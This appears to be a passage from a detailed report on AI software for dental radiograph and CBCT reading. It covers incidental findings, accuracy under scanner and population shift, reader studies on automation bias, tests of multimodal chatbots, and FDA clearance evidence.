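Other versions cover far less. According to Innolitics, a company that republishes US regulatory records, Diagnocat's US indication covers only dark areas at the root tips of permanent teeth. Innolitics' *DS Core Detect* describes another CBCT program that flags only this finding.

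### How often scans show something else

Most dental CBCT scans contain an incidental finding, meaning one unrelated to the reason for the scan. Heidepriem, Preissner and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental Findings on Large-Field-of-View Cone Beam Computed Tomography Scans*, reviewed scans of 203 patients in Berlin, all with a field of view of 11 × 10 cm. They found at least one incidental finding in 79.3% of patients. Of the findings, 89.6% lay outside the region the dentist had wanted to see, and 66% called for treatment, follow-up or further tests. About half were not dental, so even a complete list of dental findings would not have included them.

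*Incidental findings in cone beam computed tomography (CBCT) scans* (Biel, Jurt and colleagues, 2023) covers 404 implant-planning scans from a university clinic in Bern. The share of scans with an incidental finding rose with the field of view, from 72% for small fields to 98% for large ones. The reviewers judged that 31% of the patients needed further dental treatment because of an incidental finding and 5% needed a referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

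How often scans show findings in a particular structure depends on the patients and on whether the scan includes that structure. The Bern scans showed no calcified neck arteries, but more than half had small fields of view, which would rarely reach the neck. Möst, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of carotid artery calcification detected by different dental imaging techniques*, found calcification in 27.8% of 607 patients, all aged 60 or over with images that covered the area. For the jaw joints, *A retrospective cone beam computed tomography investigation of incidental findings* reports a rate of 1.47% and cites earlier rates of 2.6% to 26.5%.

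| Finding | How often on CBCT | On Diagnocat's CBCT list |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened sinus lining | 130 cases in 404 scans (Biel and colleagues) | Presumably, as an abnormal sinus |
| Sinus more than half filled | 3% (Biel and colleagues) | Presumably, as an abnormal sinus |
| Deviated nasal septum | 9% (Biel and colleagues) | No |
| Tonsil stones | 9% (Biel and colleagues) | No |
| Jaw joint changes | 2 cases in 404 scans (Biel and colleagues); 1.5% to 26.5% elsewhere | No |
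| Calcified neck arteries | 27.8% of patients aged 60 or over (Möst and colleagues) | No |
| Malignant tumours | None in 404 scans (Biel and colleagues) | Only as abnormal bone, if in the jaw |

Calcified neck arteries may indicate a higher risk of stroke. Tumours are too rare for most studies to measure. If a study finds none in 404 scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/404, or 0.7%. If one scan in 1,000 contained a tumour, investigators would need about 50,000 consecutive scans to collect 50 cases and estimate a program's sensitivity.

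Children's scans also contain many incidental findings, but few are serious. *Incidental findings from cone-beam computed tomography in children and adolescents* (Vogiatzi, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies with 1,818 patients. The share of patients with a finding varied from 0.4% to 80.3%, partly because some studies checked only one structure. Airway findings were the most common. *Prevalence and Clinical Significance of Incidental Findings in the Maxillofacial Complex* reported 1,084 findings in 250 scans of adolescents, with 1% of the findings rated severe.

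Adding categories to the software would help, but each one brings its own false alarms.

### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar data

A network learns boundaries that separate the classes in its training images. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* that these boundaries may no longer separate the classes when the images change.

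As a simplified example, suppose a program distinguishes lesions from healthy bone by a single value, which averages 0 in healthy bone and −2 in lesions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If it flags everything below −1, its sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. A new scanner that adds 0.5 to every value lowers sensitivity to 69% and raises specificity to 93%. The values keep the same order, so the AUC is still 0.92, and moving the cut-off to −0.5 restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

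If a lower radiation dose adds noise and raises the standard deviation to 1.5, sensitivity and specificity at the original cut-off both fall to 75%, and the AUC falls to 0.83. Changing the cut-off cannot recover this loss, because the noise makes the two groups overlap more.

Grey values are likely to shift between CBCT scanners because CBCT has no standard density scale. The winning ToothFairy2 program divides grey values by about 1,000, so if another scanner gives the same bone a grey value 300 higher, the program's input is about 0.3 higher. Engineers can reduce the effect by varying brightness and noise during training, but they can't anticipate every scanner.

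The table shows how five results changed when investigators tested the same network on data from elsewhere.

| Network and task | Original source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, teeth on CBCT (Dice) | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Son and colleagues, teeth on intraoral scans (Dice) | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| PAL-Net, lesions on CBCT (sensitivity) | 97.2% | 87.7% to 94.0% |
| A network for lesions on panoramic radiographs (sensitivity) | 48% | 22% |
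| Best of seven networks, teeth on difficult intraoral scans (Dice) | 93.9% | 82.3% |

Chance does not explain the drop that Son and colleagues found on CBCT, because the confidence intervals for the two sources (92.0% to 94.7% and 88.0% to 89.9%) don't overlap. The same group's result on intraoral scans held up. One possible reason is that a mesh records positions in millimetres and has no grey values that vary with the machine. But the last row shows that performance on intraoral scans can also drop sharply when patients have crowded or missing teeth.

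The winning ToothFairy2 program also did well on teeth in its external test, which used a different make of scanner.

None of these comparisons isolates the cause of a drop. A new site usually means a different scanner, different patients and different annotators, and a program can score lower just because the new annotators draw the edge of a tooth differently. To measure the effect of dose alone, investigators would have to scan the same specimen at several doses and run the same program on each scan.

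Diagnocat's manual claims more than such evidence supports. It reports consistently high performance on a broad range of scanners and concludes that the software is compatible with any CBCT scanner that produces a standard image file. However, software that can open a file from an unfamiliar scanner may still analyse it less accurately.

### Children and under-represented groups

Children's jaws contain primary teeth, unerupted permanent teeth and roots that are still growing. A program trained mainly on adults may mistake these normal features for disease.

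Turosz, Chęcińska and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assessment of Pediatric Dental Panoramic Radiographs (DPRs)*, tested one program on panoramic radiographs of 35 children, about ten years old on average, in Kielce, Poland. A dentist with four years of experience set the reference standard and consulted a surgeon in doubtful cases. The program had to assess the permanent teeth, but the images also contained 224 primary teeth.

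The program reported decay in 129 permanent teeth, and the dentist reported it in 45. The program found about three-quarters of the decayed teeth, but only 26% of its flags were correct. Specificity was still above 85% because most of the 1,120 tooth positions had no decay. The investigators suspect that the program sometimes attributed decay in a primary tooth to the permanent tooth at the same position, although the statistical link was weak.

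The program also reported 76 filled teeth where the dentist counted 33. Some of the false alarms were orthodontic brackets and molar bands, which look bright on a radiograph, as fillings do. For missing teeth, the program and the dentist reported similar totals (96 and 87) but mostly disagreed about which teeth were missing. Sensitivity was about 14%, partly because the program often did not report absent wisdom teeth.

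The program also reported too many lesions at the root tips. The open end of a growing root looks dark on a radiograph, much like a lesion, and Turosz and colleagues think this probably explains the errors. They suggest that software should take the patient's age into account and identify primary teeth, even if only so that it can ignore them. Their sample is small and they don't name the program, so the error rates don't apply to other products.

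Age limits differ between products and countries. Diagnocat's Canadian manual allows use in patients aged three and over, whereas the US indication covers only permanent teeth. DS Core Detect is for patients aged 22 and over. Innolitics' *DS Core CBCT Anatomy* describes a related program that outlines anatomy and was tested on data from patients aged 12 and over.

For other under-represented groups, the main problem is a lack of data. Root and canal shapes vary between populations, but ToothFairy2 used scans from Italy and the Netherlands, and most 3DTeethSeg scans came from France and Belgium. All the children in the Kielce study were white. The ten studies that Vogiatzi and colleagues reviewed seldom recorded ethnicity, and without it nobody can calculate accuracy by group.

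A large study can also include too few patients from a small group. If 5% of 1,000 patients belong to the group and 10% of them have a lesion, the study includes only five patients with a lesion from that group. Even if the program finds all five lesions, its true sensitivity in the group could be as low as 48%. Diagnocat's manual mentions analyses by age, sex, region and equipment, but its summary gives no results for these groups.

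Unusual anatomy doesn't always reduce accuracy. In another of the manufacturer's tests, the software outlined extra (supernumerary) teeth on CBCT about as well as normal ones, with an average Dice score of 0.94. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that the software is equally accurate on both.

### Rejecting poor scans and estimating errors

One safeguard is to reject scans that are too poor to analyse. Clinics already do this by eye. In Berlin, staff repeated five of 208 examinations, three because the patient had moved and two because the machine could not turn fully around the patient's head.

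Diagnocat's manual requires a CBCT volume of at least 50 cm³ that measures at least 2 cm in each direction, and the file must contain enough information to determine the voxel size. The smallest field in the Bern study, a cylinder 4 cm wide and 4 cm high, only just meets the volume requirement at 50.3 cm³. These requirements can exclude an incomplete or unsuitable file, but they don't measure blur or metal streaks, and the manual makes the user responsible for image quality.

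Even a reliable check of scan quality would not catch every failure, because most of the root-filled teeth that Diagnocat missed in the Karlsruhe study were in scans of good or very good quality.

Rejecting scans can also make a program look better without helping the patients whose scans are rejected. Suppose a program makes an error on 100 of 1,000 scans, and a filter rejects 100 scans that include half of those errors. Accuracy rises from 90% on all the scans to 94% on the remaining 900, but 100 patients get no result. A study of such a filter therefore needs to report how many scans it rejected.

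A program can also report its uncertainty. One method, test-time dropout, repeats the analysis several times, switching off a random part of the network's intermediate values each time. If the output varies a lot between runs, the result is uncertain. Talks and colleagues note that matching such estimates to real error rates often requires labelled images or a special training procedure. A calibration that works at one site may also fail at a new one, where a dentist would most need a warning.

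Talks and colleagues use a similar idea to compare programs on a new set of scans without any labels. The computer analyses each scan once as it is and again after a small disturbance, such as added noise. For each structure, it calculates

Consistency = 1 − (voxels whose label changes) / (voxels given that label in either run)

If a tooth has 1,000 voxels in each run and the runs share 950 of them, 100 of the 1,050 voxels labelled in either run have changed, and the consistency is about 0.90. A program with a clear boundary between classes should change few labels. In a test on ToothFairy entries, this method produced the same ranking as the average Dice score without using the reference outlines.

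This could help a hospital choose between several programs, but it doesn't show how accurate the best one is. A program that labels tooth 46 as tooth 47 in both runs is consistent but wrong. If the disturbance is too weak, every program looks stable, and if it is too strong, even good ones fail. Methods that estimate accuracy itself need assumptions about how the new images differ from the old ones. None of these safeguards adds a missing category, so a program can give stable, confident results on a scan with a tumour it cannot report.

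### General-purpose AI models

Chatbots that accept images don't have a fixed list of dental findings and could, in principle, describe anything they recognise. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in May 2026 on 500 panoramic radiographs from a Turkish dental hospital. Three other radiologists set the reference standard from CBCT scans taken on the same day. The prompt listed nine incidental findings, and the chatbots had to report whether each was present.

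| | Two radiologists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | ChatGPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all nine findings | 89.5% and 91.6% | 83.1% | 79.2% | 75.1% |
| Specificity, all nine findings | 92.0% and 93.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, calcified neck arteries | 89.2% and 91.9% | 67.6% | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Sensitivity, extensive sinus disease | 90.9% and 92.7% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 65.5% |
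| Sensitivity, salivary stones | 82.2% and 84.4% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 77.8% |

The models came close to the radiologists on some findings but did much worse on calcified arteries. Only 37 patients had them, and Claude's result was not significantly different from the radiologists' after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison also favored the radiologists, because everyone received the same reduced images but the radiologists could enlarge them and adjust the contrast, while the chatbot services may have shrunk them further.

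False alarms would be a serious problem in routine use. Claude's specificity of 89% implies about 450 false flags on the 500 radiographs, against roughly 360 correct ones. At the same error rates, about 7% of flags would be correct for a finding present in 1% of patients. The better radiologist would reach only about 12%, so the problem is partly due to the difficulty of looking for rare findings on panoramic radiographs.

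Because the prompt named the nine findings, the test doesn't show whether the models would have noticed them without being told what to look for. The test also didn't include periapical lesions, on which earlier models did very badly. *Can Large Language Models Detect Periapical Lesions in Anterior Teeth?* tested ChatGPT 5 and a Gemini Flash model between July and September 2025 on 75 periapical radiographs, about half with a lesion. Sensitivity was 97% for ChatGPT and 84% for Gemini, but specificity was only 11% for both. When ChatGPT correctly reported a lesion, it named the wrong tooth 73% of the time, so it identified both the lesion and the tooth in only about 26% of the radiographs with a lesion. In the other test of ChatGPT-5 on periapical radiographs, the model also tended to answer yes.

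The much higher specificity in the May 2026 test may reflect better models, but that test also used different images, findings and questions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the results don't cover the current versions or measure any improvement in them.

A chatbot can also omit a finding described to it in words. *Evaluating Generative AI (Microsoft Copilot) as an Adjunctive Decision-Support System* (2026) gave radiologists' written descriptions of 101 CBCT cases, without the images, to a 2024 version of Copilot. Copilot suggested at least one of the radiologist's possible diagnoses in 75% of cases. In one case, the description included a lesion in the right lower jaw and another in the left maxillary sinus, but Copilot addressed only the jaw lesion. Copilot also recommended a biopsy in 65 of the 92 cases that needed further action, compared with 37 for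 the radiologist.

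## How AI output changes dentists' decisions

The dentist makes the final diagnosis, so the error rate that matters to a patient is the dentist's error rate when using the software. This rate can't be calculated from the software's sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on which cases the dentist would have got wrong without the software and on what the dentist does when its output differs from their own reading.

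A disagreement can correct an error by the dentist. It can also introduce one, if the dentist gives up a correct judgement, or change nothing because the dentist ignores correct advice. For sensitivity, the net effect is

Sensitivity with AI = sensitivity without AI + a · S − d · D

Here S is the share of lesions that only the software finds, and a is the proportion of these that the dentist accepts. D is the share that only the dentist finds, and d is the proportion of these that the dentist drops because the software doesn't mark them. The formula assumes that dentists don't change their minds where they and the software agree.

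In the London comparison on periapical radiographs, Diagnocat found one lesion that the two endodontists had missed, while they found 22 that it had missed. With the software's help, the endodontists could therefore have found at most 80 lesions, instead of 79. If they had agreed with it in every case, they would have found only 58. If they had added its one lesion but dropped two of their own 22, they would have found 78, fewer than without it.

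Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret images with and without AI, measure the net effect of AI on clinicians' readings. Most report only totals, so sensitivity can look unchanged when AI has led clinicians to correct some errors and make an equal number of new ones.

### Lesions at the root tip

Pul, Tichy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, ran a randomised crossover trial with 30 dentists in Germany and Turkey. The dentists looked for periapical lesions on 50 panoramic radiographs. The reference standard was CBCT scans of the same patients, taken within seven days of the radiographs. Of the 1,251 teeth, 106 (8.5%) had a lesion. Each dentist drew the radiographs in blocks of five, and a slip in an opaque envelope assigned each block to be read with or without dentalXrai Pro, a commercial program that colours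 suspected findings. Every dentist read some radiographs with the program and different ones without it, so the trial can't show how often dentists changed their minds about a tooth.

Dentists' accuracy rose from 91.6% without AI to 93.3% with it, but a dentist who never reported a lesion would have scored 91.5%. AI mainly reduced false alarms, which fell from 746 to 345, or from 4.3% to 2.0% of healthy teeth. The share of reported lesions that were real rose from 48.7% to 68.6%. Sensitivity stayed at about 46%, so the dentists still missed more than half of the lesions.

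On another set of images, the same program without a dentist had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 87%. The dentists who used it had a specificity of 98%, so they evidently rejected many of its flags.

The averages conceal large differences by experience. Each cell in the table gives the result without AI, then with it.

| Experience | Dentists | Sensitivity | Healthy teeth flagged | Accuracy |
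|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 17 | 44.0% → 49.1% | 4.4% → 1.9% | 91.2% → 94.0% |
| 11 to 15 years | 6 | 46.9% → 42.6% | 4.9% → 1.9% | 91.0% → 93.2% |
| More than 15 years | 7 | 50.8% → 41.4% | 3.8% → 2.5% | 93.0% → 91.9% |

Per 1,000 teeth, the least experienced dentists found about four more lesions with AI and raised 23 fewer false alarms. The most experienced dentists missed about eight more lesions with AI and raised 12 fewer false alarms. If four false alarms count as much as one missed lesion, as in the earlier net benefit example, the most experienced dentists performed worse with the software. Pul and colleagues suggest that prompts can disrupt an experienced dentist's intuition. But this group included only seven dentists, and the trial was only large enough to test the overall effect. The trial's senior author, Falk Schwendicke, co-founded the company that makes the software.

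In *The influence of a deep learning tool* (Hamdan, Uribe and colleagues, 2025), specialists also gained little from AI. Four oral radiologists read 68 periapical radiographs, first without AI and later with the program Denti.AI. The study used CBCT only to confirm whether a lesion was present. The radiologists were faster with AI, but their sensitivity, specificity and AUC did not change significantly. They always read with AI second, so practice may explain part of the time saved. Four readers are also too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Aloufi describes an earlier test of the same software, also on 68 periapical radiographs, in which eight dentists became 8.6% more accurate at detecting lesions.

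### Decay

Early trials mostly found that AI made dentists more sensitive at detecting decay. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a 2026 review, describes two of them. Devlin and colleagues had 23 dentists read 24 bitewings with or without the program AssistDent. Sensitivity was 75.8% with the program and 44.3% without it, but specificity was 85.4% with it and 96.3% without it. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 tooth surfaces had decay, dentists using the program would find about 32 more decayed surfaces and raise about 98 more false alarms. In a crossover trial of dentalXrai Pro by Mertens and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with the program, without a significant change in specificity. The reviewers rate the certainty that AI benefits clinicians as very low.

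In a 2023 Danish trial summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education*, the AI software AssistDent did not help students find decay confined to the enamel. Of the 74 students, those with AI agreed with the reference on 42% of the decayed surfaces and those without it on 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two studies published in September 2026 help explain why results differ. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists in Amsterdam judged 369 tooth surfaces on 25 bitewings, first without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with dentalXrai Pro. In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 12 dentists with up to three years' experience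 read 402 panoramic radiographs from three Chinese hospitals. They also read every image twice, four weeks apart, but in random order.

| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Software alone | With AI | Specificity without AI | Software alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Amsterdam | 59% | 55% | 60% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| General dentists, Amsterdam | 72% | 55% | 64% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
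| Radiologists, Amsterdam | 78% | 55% | 70% | 91% | 99% | 94% |
| Early-career dentists, China | 67% | 79% | 82% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Readers' errors tended to become more like the software's. In Amsterdam, the program missed more decay than the dentists and radiologists did but raised very few false alarms. With its help, they missed more decay and raised fewer false alarms than they did without it. The general dentists missed about 12 more of the 152 decayed surfaces and wrongly flagged about 11 fewer of the 217 sound ones. In China, the software was more sensitive than the average reader, and readers' sensitivity rose when they used it.

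The two studies also differ in difficulty, because the Amsterdam images showed mostly early decay, while the Chinese study counted only decay that had reached the dentine. In both, experts reading the same images set the reference standard. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues tested how closely readers matched the experts' judgement of each lesion's depth. Only the students' improvement was statistically significant, but the groups of dentists and radiologists were too small for a firm conclusion.

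The Amsterdam readers also felt more confident when they used AI, including when they were wrong. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so their confidence became a poorer guide to which findings needed a second look.

With AI, all 12 dentists in the Chinese study became more sensitive, by 5 to 37 percentage points, and nine became more sensitive than the software. Average reading time fell from 65 to 50 seconds per radiograph. Even with AI, about half of the teeth they marked as decayed were sound, and about 40% of patients without decay got a false alarm. Some of the study's authors work for DeepCare, a dental AI company.

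### Correct advice that dentists ignore

Readers can also benefit too little from the software because they trust it too rarely. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether removing deep decay would expose the pulp. Their F1 score was 0.59 on their own and only 0.61 when they could see the software's predictions, while the software alone scored 0.71. They would have scored higher by copying it.

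*The impact of training dental students* reports a pilot trial with 18 students, in which those trained to use the software agreed with it on 83% of cases and those without training on 76%. The trained and untrained groups had almost the same F1 scores, at 0.63 and 0.62 respectively, possibly because the trained students accepted more of the software's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. The pilot was too small to settle this, and the investigators calculated that a full trial would need at least 31 students per group.

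### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, can lead a dentist to accept a false flag or stop looking where the software has flagged nothing. Mehrabanian (2026) suggests in *Automation bias*, a letter to the *British Dental Journal*, that blame contributes to this bias, because a dentist who overrules correct software bears full responsibility, whereas an error shared with the software can be seen as a system failure. The letter gives no data on how often dentists reason this way.

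No published dental experiment appears to have deliberately included wrong AI advice. The closest is Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022), *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*, in which 41 dental students in Houston judged whether five molars had lost bone between their roots. Half of the students also saw the radiographs with the software's markings. The software was right about four teeth but marked bone loss on the fifth, where three periodontists had agreed there was none.

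The two groups differed significantly only on that fifth tooth, where students who saw the marking were more likely to report bone loss, even though the investigators had told them the software was about 80% accurate. This evidence is suggestive but weak. With five comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference up to 23% of the time. The periodontists also often disagreed before reaching consensus, so the software's answer may not have been clearly wrong.

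Breast screening provides stronger evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial program. In the 14 cases where the program missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these cases with AI, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

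Readers did not simply follow the program, since their specificity rose from 21% to 39% in the 14 cases where it raised a false alarm. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for their lower sensitivity, but a general reluctance to recall women in the second round could have both lowered sensitivity and raised specificity.

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by varying the advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms and made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The suggestions came from a fictitious AI, and the first ten were all correct to win the readers' trust. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Warnings may not prevent this effect. *Responsible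 Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

The size of the effect in mammography can't be applied directly to dentistry. A screening radiologist mainly has the images, but a dentist can also examine the tooth, test the pulp and ask about pain, any of which may reveal a lesion that the software missed. The mammography test set also had an unusually high proportion of cancers (40 of 60 cases).

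Other differences suggest that dentists could be at greater risk. The harm arises when the software misses something, and Diagnocat missed about half of the lesions in the London radiographs. In mammography, the fall from 71% to 39% means that readers lost about 45% of the findings they made without AI. If the London endodontists had lost the same share of the 22 lesions that only they found, their sensitivity would have dropped from 65% to about 58%, even after adding the one lesion that only the software found. This calculation is only illustrative, but experienced readers also had lower sensitivity with AI in the trial by Pul and colleagues and in Amsterdam.

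### When the dentist sees the output

AI output can save the most time when dentists see it before forming their own opinion, but that is also when it influences them most. An extreme case is a program that writes the first draft of a report. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) had radiologists edit AI-written reports on CBCT scans instead of writing their own. Omissions fell at every level of experience, and novices made 0.73 fewer per report in the findings section. Incorrect statements became less common in some dental specialties but more common in others, which suggests that editors left some of the draft's errors in place. The study simulated the workflow with past cases from one Chinese hospital.

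Readers may be more sceptical of an AI opinion than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and a human as the first of two readers. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the program had lower specificity at the chosen threshold.

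An alternative is to show the output only after the reader has recorded a judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study from general radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. Students gained a similar 13.0 points but lost twice as much, 9.6 points. On these figures, students would benefit on average only if the AI was right in more than about 42% of cases, compared with 26% for all participants. Some automation bias therefore remains after a recorded first reading, but the reader's original answer is preserved, so any change is visible and can be questioned.

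Examining the image before seeing the AI output does not necessarily take longer overall. In the study by Wu, Hou and colleagues, early-career dentists could examine the radiograph before switching on the coloured overlay, and they were still about 15 seconds faster than without AI.

The software can also select cases for more attention without showing dentists its predictions. In *AI-initiated second opinions*, 25 students in Copenhagen predicted whether treatment for deep decay would expose the pulp in 290 patients, and their predictions were compared with the actual outcomes. The software's prediction differed from the student's in 30% of readings. Replacing the student's answer in those readings with another student's, in a computer simulation, raised the average F1 score from 0.586 to 0.645. Asking two more students about every case and taking the majority view raised it only to 0.608.

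This method prevents the software from influencing anyone directly, but it misses mistakes that the software and the first reader share, because no one asks for a second opinion when they agree. It also gives up some of the possible benefit, since the software alone scored 0.71.

None of these dental studies directly compared the orders in which a dentist can view the image and the software's output. Even in mammography, RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that researchers are still testing whether to show the output at once or only on request. For now, a dentist who is better than the software at finding a particular disease has good reason to examine the image first, because the main danger is missing something the dentist would have found alone but the software does not flag.

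### Overtreatment

The concern that AI leads to overtreatment comes largely from the trial by Mertens and colleagues, in which dentists with AI found more decay and chose invasive treatment more often. Pul and colleagues found a shift in the other direction, with dentists recommending root canal treatment or another invasive procedure in 26.8% of cases with AI and 29.0% without it, and waiting in 23.0% with AI and 20.7% without it. The share of cases sent for further tests, such as CBCT, stayed at about 50%. The shift was not significant in the main comparison (P = 0.265) and only borderline in one of the statistical models.

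These percentages may understate the effect because they probably refer only to teeth in which the dentist had reported a lesion, although the paper does not say so. Dentists reported 1,450 lesions without AI and 1,095 with it, from nearly the same number of teeth. If the percentages do refer only to teeth with reported lesions, invasive recommendations fell from about 420 to 293, or by 30%, mainly because dentists reported fewer lesions.

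Both trials tested dentalXrai Pro. It helped dentists detect a larger share of caries in the caries trial and raise fewer false alarms in the root-tip trial, so the product alone does not determine how dentists' decisions change. Schwendicke co-authored both trials, and Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries* reports that the company behind the product grew out of a project he co-founded at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

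Whether more or less treatment is better depends on the case. An additional filling may be justified if the decay is deep, and waiting may leave an infection untreated. The experts in the Amsterdam study recommended monitoring 87 of 96 surfaces with enamel decay and filling only two. They recommended filling 35 of 52 surfaces with decay in the outer dentine. Whether software that finds more enamel decay causes overtreatment therefore depends on how dentists respond to the additional findings.

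A trial at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands was designed to measure how AI affects dentists' decisions when they check for decay. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, lists 25 dentists and a planned completion date of June 2, 2026. According to Veeva's copy, each dentist plans treatment from the same bitewings with and without AI, a month apart, and the software marks decay but does not suggest a treatment. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Dental Tribune reports that a systematic review from April 2026 could not draw any conclusion about AI's effect on treatment decisions or treatment success.

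The effect of showing marked images to patients is also unknown. A coloured outline could help a patient understand why a tooth needs treatment, but a false mark could also persuade a patient to accept an unnecessary filling. In the trials described here, dentists judged stored images, so no patients decided whether to accept treatment. Investigators could measure the effect by randomly assigning patients to see their own radiographs with or without the marks, then having independent dentists judge whether the treatment each patient accepted was necessary.

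## What regulators clear and on what evidence

The trials of AI-assisted reading measured dentists' answers rather than patients' health, and US law does not require evidence about health before a company sells most dental imaging software. Companies usually bring this software to market through a 510(k) clearance, for which they must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

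The predicate can work on a different type of image from the new program. The predicate for Diagnocat's CBCT program was an Overjet program for periapical radiographs, according to the FDA's summary (2026). Both programs mark dark areas at root tips for a dentist to check. This shared purpose doesn't show that Diagnocat's program is accurate on CBCT, so the manufacturer also submitted tests on CBCT scans.

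### Outlining, marking and diagnosing

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and the strictest, class III, requires premarket approval. In an order in the Federal Register (2020), the agency moved software that marks suspected findings, including decay on dental radiographs, from class III to class II. Companies can therefore use the 510(k) route, but they must show that the software improves readers' performance. They may not sell it to replace a clinician's review, to sort cases by urgency or to recommend a diagnosis.

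Software that only outlines anatomy usually falls under image processing, a category that includes segmentation and three-dimensional display, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*. Such software does not have to improve readers' performance.

Programs that diagnose or sort cases are in separate categories from those that mark findings. The diagnostic category in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* does not cover ordinary dental disease. A company with clearance for marking can therefore offer software that highlights a dark area at a root tip, but may not market it as diagnosing an infection.

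### Test data for four programs

Manufacturers write the summaries that the FDA publishes. The table compares Diagnocat with three other programs. The FDA cleared Pearl's Second Opinion Panoramic on November 14, 2025 (FDA, 2025), Dentsply Sirona's DS Core Detect on January 7, 2026 (FDA, 2026), Diagnocat on January 15, 2026, and VELMENI for DENTISTS 3D on July 23, 2026 (FDA, 2026). All four are for permanent teeth only.

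| | Diagnocat | DS Core Detect | VELMENI 3D | Second Opinion Panoramic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CBCT | CBCT | CBCT | Panoramic radiograph |
| Task | Marks dark areas at root tips | Marks dark areas at root tips | Outlines anatomy | Marks decay, dark areas at root tips and impacted wisdom teeth |
| Minimum age | 22 | 22 | 15 | 16 |
| Test images | 285 | 306 | 127 | 795 |
| Reference standard | Expert radiologists | Consensus, readers not described | Not described | Agreement of at least three of four dentists |
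| Software alone | Sensitivity 85.4%, specificity 99.1% | Sensitivity 66%, specificity 97% (standard setting) | Dice 0.957 for teeth, 0.914 for the nerve canal | Sensitivity 82% for root tips, 77% for decay |
| Readers with software | AUC rose from 0.894 to 0.921 | Sensitivity rose from 42.1% to 64.9% | No reader study reported | Sensitivity rose by 20 points for root tips, 12 for decay |

Diagnocat's figures look much better than the 61.2% sensitivity and 95.0% specificity from Karlsruhe, but the two tests may have used very different teeth. The company's summary doesn't give lesion sizes, the share of teeth that were root-filled, or confidence intervals. It also omits the number of readers and their sensitivity and specificity, so it's unclear whether the 0.027 rise in their AUC came from finding more lesions or raising fewer false alarms.

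Dentsply Sirona published more detail about DS Core Detect. At the standard setting, it found 73% of lesions larger than 8 mm³, the volume of a sphere about 2.5 mm across, but only 50% of smaller ones. A high-sensitivity setting raised overall sensitivity to 78% and lowered specificity to 93%. If 5% of teeth had a lesion, about 54% of flags would be correct at the standard setting and 37% at the more sensitive one.

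The software again flagged root-filled teeth more often than untreated ones, whether or not they had a lesion. At the standard setting, sensitivity was 75% for root-filled teeth and 56% for untreated teeth, and specificity was 90% for root-filled teeth and 98% for untreated teeth. The results by scanner cover only Dentsply Sirona's own machines, so they are weak evidence of how the software performs on scans from other makes.

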